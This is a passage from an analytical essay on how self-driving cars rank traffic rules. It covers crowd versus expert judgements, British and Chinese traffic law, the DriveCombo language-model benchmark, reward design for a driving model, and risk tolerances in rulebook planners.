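For the first conflict, the experts, the crowd and German law agree, at least when the vehicle is empty or the impact with it would be mild. One pair can't show whether people would still protect the pedestrian if that meant a severe crash with an occupied car.

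The second row is relevant to the case the experts disagreed about, in which someone is walking along the edge of a narrow road. Only the 2021 order has the car cross the centre line to leave room. Highway Code Rule 160 tells drivers to keep left but makes an exception for passing parked vehicles or pedestrians in the road. Rule 163 advises leaving at least two metres when passing a person who is walking in the road. With no oncoming traffic and no solid line, British guidance therefore supports the 2021 order.

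It doesn't support that order when a car is coming the other way. The driver should then slow down and wait behind the pedestrian. Both rulebooks would also prefer waiting, provided it breaks no rule except a progress rule at the bottom. The difference between them matters only when none of the planner's candidate paths lets the car wait safely.

In the third row, the crowd may be closer to the Highway Code than the experts were. The advice to leave two metres applies to a person walking in the road, for example where there is no pavement, but the pedestrian in the crowd's pair was off the road. A driver who kept a steady course in lane might have been following British guidance, and violated the 2021 rulebook only because of the distance its designers chose.

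The speed-limit row may conflict with the law. Under the 2021 order, a car should exceed the limit by any amount if that is the only way to avoid passing slightly too close to a vehicle beside it. British law has no general exception for this. In practice the car could usually brake, which would keep both rules, so the rulebook would also prefer braking. When the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland first consulted on automated vehicles in 2018, they asked whether such vehicles should ever be allowed to exceed the limit, mount the pavement or edge through a crowd of pedestrians, which suggests that existing law didn't give programmers a clear answer.

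### Why the votes are weak evidence about the law

The annotators judged what was reasonable, so even a unanimous vote for crossing the centre line doesn't show whether they thought the manoeuvre was legal or thought it was illegal but sensible, a distinction that matters in court.

The 2021 lane rule counts even legal crossings as violations, so annotators who accept a violation of it may not be accepting any breach of traffic law. A priority order fitted to their votes could rank lane keeping near the bottom because many of the crossings were lawful.

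Helou and colleagues also don't assign the two simulated maps to a country or state, so we can't look up the speed limit's legal basis, the exceptions for a solid line or the duty to give way at a particular junction. The annotators all had driving experience in North America, but traffic laws differ between its states and provinces, so an annotator from California may judge a clip by different standards than one from Ontario.

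The simulated roads have no traffic lights or stop signs, which are among the clearest legal instructions drivers receive. The dataset therefore tests people mainly where the law is vague. For example, the required gap beside a parked car is usually a matter of judgment. If annotators rank clearance above lane markings, that doesn't suggest they would accept running a red light to gain clearance.

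For a legal comparison, traffic lawyers in a named jurisdiction would need to label the same clips. They would have to judge each manoeuvre, including whether an exception applied, instead of checking which of the 14 rules had a positive score. Until someone does this, a rulebook's 79% or 81% agreement with the crowd can't be read as a rate of legal compliance.

### Reasonable driving and common practice

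The case for treating crowd judgments as legally relevant is stronger where the law itself uses an open standard. California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent for the weather, visibility and traffic. In Britain, careless driving means driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. Someone has to judge how such standards apply in each case, because no statute can list the right gap for every vehicle and road condition.

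Experienced drivers are a sensible group to ask because they know how other people behave. A large sample of them can show that a rule is much too strict, as the vote on the roadside pedestrian did. Their judgments also help predict which manoeuvres will surprise other road users. This matters because an automated car that repeatedly confuses the drivers behind it isn't driving especially carefully, even if it follows every marking.

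However, the legal standard is what a competent and careful driver would do, and most drivers may fall below it on a particular point. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The court held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care, so common practice is evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it.

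Rolling stops are the obvious driving example. Many people slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely, especially when nobody else is around. A test version of Tesla's driver-assistance software let cars roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph when it detected nobody nearby. In February 2022, after meetings with the US road-safety regulator, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to remove the feature. People watching videos of empty junctions might well have called the behaviour reasonable, but it was illegal, and the software could have failed to detect someone.

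Chang and colleagues give a less clear-cut example, a Tesla that enters the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret this as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Their own default order ranks comfort below that, as one of its two lowest groups. Many drivers would go round the puddle on an empty road, and whether that is legal depends on the markings and on what they can see ahead. Where the line is solid, the manoeuvre would be unlawful even if people voted for it.

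The votes are therefore best used within the limits of the law. Where a statute gives a definite instruction, such as stopping at a stop sign, the rulebook should follow it. Where the law requires reasonable clearance or speed, the votes can help choose the number, subject to evidence about crashes. Censi and colleagues similarly proposed learning from local driving culture below fixed safety rules. Here, the fixed rules would also include clear legal duties.

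This division won't always be easy to apply. A lawful exception often includes a reasonable-care condition, such as "provided the road is clear", and someone must still decide how clear the road has to be. But the crowd would be judging whether that condition holds rather than whether the line matters.

### One priority list for five countries

The most explicit list of legal priorities in recent research comes from a test for language models. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveCombo*, wrote about 70,000 multiple-choice questions on the traffic rules of the United States, China, the UK, Japan and Australia. The hardest questions combine rules that give contradictory instructions. To determine the right answer, the researchers used this order, highest first:

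1. Pedestrian safety
2. Making way for emergency vehicles
3. Directions from people controlling traffic on the spot
4. Traffic lights
5. Traffic signs
6. Road markings
7. Right of way between road users
8. Defensive driving
9. Emergency exceptions

Ma and colleagues present the list as a summary, citing two Chinese texts, the Road Traffic Safety Law and its implementing regulations. Part of the list has good legal support. Article 38 of the Chinese law requires road users to follow signals, and to follow a police officer's directions when one is controlling traffic. The Vienna Convention supports the same step and also ranks lights above priority signs. But neither Chinese text contains the nine-step order, and the UK is the only one of the five countries that is a party to the Convention.

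The researchers build separate rule sets for each country and name the jurisdiction in each question, but they describe only one priority order for all five countries, which can give the wrong answer. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind a British driver waiting at a red light. Making way for the ambulance ranks above obeying the light, so under that order the driver should move through the junction if that is the only way to clear a path. But Highway Code Rule 219 advises drivers to let emergency vehicles pass while complying with all traffic signs, which in British law include traffic lights, so the driver should stay behind the line.

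The position of defensive driving, eighth in the order, is also odd. Under a strict order, it counts only when the first seven rules don't settle the choice, so a driver with right of way should use it even when caution would suggest holding back. The Highway Code instead gives no one an absolute right of way and advises drivers always to give way if that could help avoid an incident. In law, careful driving is a duty that applies alongside all the other rules.

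"Emergency exceptions" rank last, and Ma and colleagues don't define them. An exception to a rule works only if it overrides that rule. If these exceptions rank below everything else, they can never excuse disobeying a sign or road marking.

Some of the conflicts may disappear once the exceptions are included. The researchers treat two speed rules as conflicting if no speed satisfies both, and their examples of such limits include a minimum of 110 km/h on expressways and a maximum of 30 km/h when visibility is below 50 metres. Article 81 of the Chinese regulations resolves the apparent conflict on a foggy expressway. When visibility there is below 50 metres, the maximum is 20 km/h and drivers must leave at the nearest exit. This rule replaces the ordinary minimum, so no ranking is necessary. If one classed the minimum as a traffic sign and slowing for fog as defensive driving, the nine-step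 list would put the minimum first, dangerously requiring at least 110 km/h in dense fog.

Thirty human drivers answered a sample of 100 questions from each difficulty level and chose the official answer more than 98% of the time. This suggests that most answers look sensible to drivers, but it is weaker evidence for the order of the priorities. The wrong options were written to contain errors such as minor violations or incorrect yielding, so a driver could reject them without agreeing with all nine steps. Ma and colleagues don't report which countries the drivers came from.

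Language models did far worse. The best of the 14 models, GPT-5 pro, answered 44% of the conflict questions correctly, against 87% of those about a single rule. Poor reasoning may explain much of that drop, but a model that correctly applied British law to the ambulance question would also lose a mark. To separate safety from compliance, the question-writing model is instructed to avoid making the safest option automatically correct, so the legal authority of the answer key is especially important. One worked example in those instructions has the wrong key. According to its explanation, a driver should pull over for an ambulance, but the listed answer is to maintain speed.

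### Training a car on the Highway Code

A second project starts from published rules instead of a priority list. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a model that turns camera images and vehicle data into steering and throttle commands. They first trained it to imitate an automated driver in a simulator. They then rewarded it for passing three checks based on the Highway Code:

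- Rule 125, on adapting speed to conditions. The check takes the lowest of four speed thresholds, for road layout, other road users, weather and visibility.
- Rule 126, on following distance. The check multiplies a normal stopping distance by the largest of several factors, such as one for a wet road.
- "Rule H", on giving way. The check looks for the start of braking when, for example, a pedestrian is waiting to cross a road that the car is turning into.

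These checks have a clearer official source than the nine-step list, but they don't encode the law exactly. Rules 125 and 126 are mostly advice. Dagda and colleagues describe their equations as their own numerical interpretation, and a court wouldn't be bound by their thresholds. The giving-way check also counts failing to stop for someone on a zebra crossing, which is a legal requirement, the same as failing to give way to someone waiting at a side road, which is only advice.

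The reward has no priority order, so the hierarchy in Rule H1 does not affect its size. Each check that applies to a scene scores +1 for a pass and −1 for a violation, and the reward is the average of these scores plus 0.05 times the share of checks passed. If all three checks apply and the car passes them all, the reward is 1.05. If the car fails one, the reward is about 0.37, whether it drove too close to the car in front or failed to brake for a child.

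The combined reward also subtracts the squared difference between the model's controls and the automated driver's. With throttle measured from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.83 gives a penalty of about 0.68, the same as failing one of three checks. So if the automated driver accelerated hard where a rule required slowing down, the model could get a higher reward by breaking the rule. A rulebook that ranked the rule strictly above imitation would prevent this.

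Training nevertheless changed the model's behaviour a great deal. On about 3,600 test images, the best version passed 97.6% of the checks, up from 92.9% for the model trained by imitation alone. That model failed the giving-way check every time it applied, while the best version always passed it. The score for following distance improved much less, from 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Another experiment makes the giving-way result harder to interpret. When Dagda and colleagues removed the giving-way check from the reward and trained only on speed and distance, the model still failed the check only 6.1% of the time. It may have learned to brake more often in general, which would be enough to pass because the check requires only that the car start braking. The fully trained model did brake more often than versions trained with two other methods, on 38.7% of straight stretches compared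 with about 30%.

The tests use the same encoded checks as the training, so 97.6% measures agreement with the researchers' version of three rules, not how often the car would drive lawfully in Britain. Such checks could be useful in a rulebook, particularly if lawyers reviewed the thresholds and separated legal requirements from advice. Someone would still have to decide what the car should do when braking for a pedestrian leaves too little room for the vehicle behind, because the Highway Code doesn't assign weights for such conflicts.

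## Can priorities judged on finished clips guide a car that faces uncertain outcomes?

The annotators in the Reasonable Crowd study saw how each clip ended before they voted. A car must choose its path without knowing whether a pedestrian will step into the road or the driver behind will fail to brake. It can only predict the possible outcomes and estimate how likely each one is.

Annotators seem to object to driving that looks dangerous even if nobody gets hurt, as their vote against passing pedestrians at speed suggests. But the videos gave no probabilities, so a vote like this mixes how likely the annotators thought a collision was with how much risk they would accept.

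### One or two chances in a million

Suppose a car can take one of two paths. Path A stays in the lane and has a two in a million chance of a collision. Path B crosses a lane line by 30 cm and has a one in a million chance. The collision rule outranks lane keeping. It scores 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is the chance of a collision.

If the car compares expected scores lexicographically, it chooses B, and would do so even if B's collision risk were lower by only one in a trillion. Two different paths almost never have the same estimated risk, so the collision rule would decide nearly every choice and the lower rules would hardly matter. A rounding error in the car's estimates might even make it cross a line.

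A risk tolerance prevents this by counting only the part of a risk that exceeds a set limit.

| Tolerance, chances in a million | A's collision score | B's collision score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | B |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | B |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | A, because it stays in lane |

The order of the rules is the same in all three rows, but the choice changes.

Votes on finished clips can't determine which row is right. If neither path ends in a collision, people will presumably prefer A because it stays in lane. If only one path ends in a collision, they will prefer the other path. Someone who would accept a risk of three in a million would give the same answers as someone who would accept none. The tolerance is therefore a separate value judgment, and even a perfect fit to the clip data would not determine it.

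### Adding risk to a rulebook

In March 2026, Wongpiromsarn extended rulebooks to choices like this one. In this method, each possible situation, such as an attentive or a distracted pedestrian, has a probability. Other road users can react to the car's path, unlike those in the Reasonable Crowd videos. Each path therefore has a range of possible violation scores on each rule.

The designer chooses a risk measure for each rule, which reduces this range to one number. There are four common choices:

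- The expected value is the average score, weighted by probability.
- The worst case is the highest possible score.
- Value at risk is the score that the path will stay at or below with a chosen probability, such as 99%.
- Conditional value at risk is roughly the average score in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%.

The designer also sets a tolerance for each rule. If *ρ(x)* is the risk of path *x* on a rule and *γ* is the tolerance, the path's score on that rule is

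max(*ρ(x)* − *γ*, 0)

The usual rulebook comparison then ranks the paths, still without cycles.

Wongpiromsarn also proves that when the car chooses an optimal path, meaning that no other path is strictly better, any alternative with a lower risk score on one rule must have some chance of doing worse than the chosen path on a rule of no lower priority. That rule can explain the car's choice. The proof requires only that a risk measure never gives one path a lower risk score than another if the first path's violations are always at least as bad.

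A less reassuring result is that the optimal paths are exactly those within every tolerance, if any exist. With a collision tolerance of three in a million, a path with a risk of 2.9 in a million therefore ties with one at 0.1 in a million if both meet every other tolerance. The rulebook doesn't favor the safer path, even when that path is no worse under any other rule. As with the tolerance for small breaches, a designer could fix this by adding a second collision rule, with no tolerance, near the bottom of the order.

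### Four ways to pass pedestrians

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a sidewalk 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.1% chance that a pedestrian will enter the road whatever the car does. Slowing at all adds a 0.9% chance, because a pedestrian may think the car is giving way, and braking harder than 3 m/s² adds another 1%.

The collision score is the square of the impact speed. Avoiding collisions ranks first and lane keeping second. Passenger comfort and helping the flow of traffic rank below both and are not ranked against each other.

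| Manoeuvre | Chance of collision | Expected collision score | Worst collision score | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and lane | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | Traffic flow, slightly |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Move over by 1 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

Any of the four can be best. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car should keep its speed and lane. If the designer accepts only a smaller chance, the car should move over if the lane rule tolerates a deviation of 1 m, and otherwise brake to a stop.

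Slowing gently is best if the designer uses the worst case for collisions, sets the tolerance at 175 or slightly above, and doesn't tolerate the lane deviation. It is ten times as likely to hit someone as keeping speed, but would hit them at about 13 metres per second instead of 15. Few people would consider that a good trade, so the choice of risk measure needs as much scrutiny as the tolerance.

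At a 0.1% tolerance, a car that passed ten such groups a day would hit someone about once every 100 days. The probabilities are invented, so this isn't an estimate of real danger, but it shows that we can't tell whether a tolerance for one manoeuvre is strict without knowing how often the car will make it.

The example also leaves out oncoming traffic, which makes moving over look free of collision risk. Wongpiromsarn based it on an incident in Romania in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving around a person who had fallen into the road.

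The paper credits its rules to Helou and colleagues, but the 14 rules in their 2021 rulebook don't include traffic flow or comfort. The example also omits their rule about keeping clear of pedestrians who are off the road, which outranks lane keeping and could count against driving straight past. Wongpiromsarn says the lack of a single best manoeuvre fits the 2021 finding that people disagree about how to drive. However, those people were judging finished clips, so their votes don't show whether they would also disagree about how much risk to accept.

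### Searching for a path within the tolerances

The March paper compares paths that a planner has already proposed. Existing rulebook algorithms can search for a path, but only if the risk measure is the expected value and the scores of successive parts of a drive can be added together. In September 2026, Wongpiromsarn published a search method that works with any risk measure, as long as a small change in the path causes only a limited change in risk.

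The algorithm takes the rules in order of priority. For each rule, it divides the space of possible paths into regions, calculates the risk at the centre of each, and uses the limit on how fast risk can change to bound the risk elsewhere in the region. It discards regions that can't contain the best path and splits the widest remaining one. All paths that meet the rule's tolerance go on to the next rule. If the algorithm finds none, it keeps the paths that do at least as well as the best one found so far.

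The search can stop at any time and return a path. For each rule, it also returns an upper limit on how much better any other path that passed the earlier rules could have done on that rule. These limits shrink to zero with more computing time, under some further assumptions.

Wongpiromsarn first tested the method on an artificial problem with a known answer. The method ruled out unsuitable regions faster than two versions of a standard search, but the problem had only one rule, so the test didn't cover priorities among rules.

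The other test simulated a car merging between two vehicles on a highway under 200 combinations of driver behaviour, including some in which drivers reacted late or not at all. Avoiding collisions ranked first, followed by not making the rear driver brake hard, keeping a three-second gap, and comfort. The starting path exceeded the braking tolerance by 0.28 m/s². The final path met the first three tolerances and reduced the discomfort score from 0.60 to 0.40.

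The search found this path within 22 milliseconds, excluding the time spent simulating the other drivers, which a real car would also have to do. The test also involved no trade-off against collisions, because the algorithm's bounds placed every path in the search space within the collision tolerance from the start.

What a rule permits can depend heavily on its tolerance, which a regulator could not learn from the order of the rules alone. In this test, the gap rule requires three seconds but tolerates an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst tenth of cases, so a one-second gap is acceptable. The collision rule tolerates an average overlap of 1.5 cm between the vehicles in the worst 5% of cases. This would allow one collision in the 200 simulations if the vehicles overlapped by no more than 15 cm.

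### Planners that apply a given order

Other recent planners are designed to apply given priorities quickly. The direct approach is successive optimization, in which the planner finds the lowest possible violation of the top rule, then minimizes violation of the next rule without making the first any worse, and so on. This respects the order, but the planner can settle early on a path that does well on the top rule and leaves no good options for the others.

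*Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) instead combines all the rules in a weighted sum and gradually shrinks the weights on the lower-priority ones. The paper compares this method with successive optimization in 15 versions of a scene where a vehicle cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. The weighted method usually changed lanes and drove past, while successive optimization always waited behind. With a small tolerance on each rule, the weighted method's result ranked better under the given priority order in 13 of the 15 versions.

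The new method did better than successive optimization in 13 of the 15 versions. In the other two, it briefly broke the speed limit in one and left the road for the shoulder in the other. Its average violations of the top three rules, including collision avoidance, were higher than those of successive optimization. If the 15 versions were equally likely outcomes of one decision, comparing expected scores would favour successive optimization.

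A simpler method uses fixed weights that differ greatly between groups of rules. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights to rank safety above traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. On 16 safety and regulatory rules, the planner's average compliance was 0.04 percentage points below that of recorded human drivers. The gap was larger on some rules, such as 2.3 points on the speed limit.

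Hajieghrary and colleagues say their weights favour the priority order but don't strictly enforce it. Their planner also squares the size of each breach, so a very small breach adds almost nothing to the penalty. In effect the planner tolerates small breaches, but how much it tolerates depends on the penalty formula, not on anyone's judgment of what is acceptable.

A single number can preserve a strict order if the scores are rounded. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach. Suppose a planner rounds two rules' scores to whole numbers from 0 to 7, where lower is better, then multiplies the higher rule's score by 8 and adds the lower rule's. A path with scores of 2 and 7 gets 23, which beats the 24 of a path with scores of 3 and 0, as a lexicographic comparison requires. The size of the rounding steps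 determines which differences are too small to matter.

### Asking people about risk

None of these five papers takes its priorities from human judgments. Wongpiromsarn's March example adapts an order written by experts, and the planners start from orders their designers supply. Hajieghrary and colleagues use recorded human driving, but only as a benchmark and a weak guide for the planner's path. Wongpiromsarn leaves the learning of priorities and tolerances to future work, and suggests learning them from expert demonstrations or observed safety outcomes.

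Researchers could instead pause a video before the outcome, show two possible paths, state the chance and severity of a collision for each, and ask people to choose between them. In the lane example, they would start with equal risks and raise the risk of staying in lane until the person preferred to cross the line.

The questions should also test whether people use a tolerance at all. Suppose that in one question, staying in lane has a risk of two in a million and crossing the line has a risk of one in a million. In another, the risks are 102 and 101 in a million. Someone with a tolerance of 50 in a million would stay in lane in the first case and cross in the second. Someone who weighs the extra risk against the lane violation would make the same choice both times, because the extra risk is one in a million in each.

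Varying the severity would help to choose a risk measure. If the score is the square of the speed, a four in a million chance of hitting a pedestrian at 5 metres per second has the same expected score as a one in a million chance of hitting one at 10. A person would choose the slower impact if they care most about the worst case, or the rarer one if they care most about how often people get hit.

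Such small chances are hard to imagine, so the survey should also state them as collisions per year for a whole fleet. Some questions should ask respondents to imagine being in the car, and others to imagine being on the sidewalk, because a manoeuvre that protects a pedestrian may endanger a passenger.

A car could use the answers only if it could estimate risks that small. If a path has a one in a thousand chance of a collision, there is an 82% chance that 200 independent simulations will show no collision, so a planner that relies on 200 simulations can't tell whether a path meets a tolerance of three in a million.
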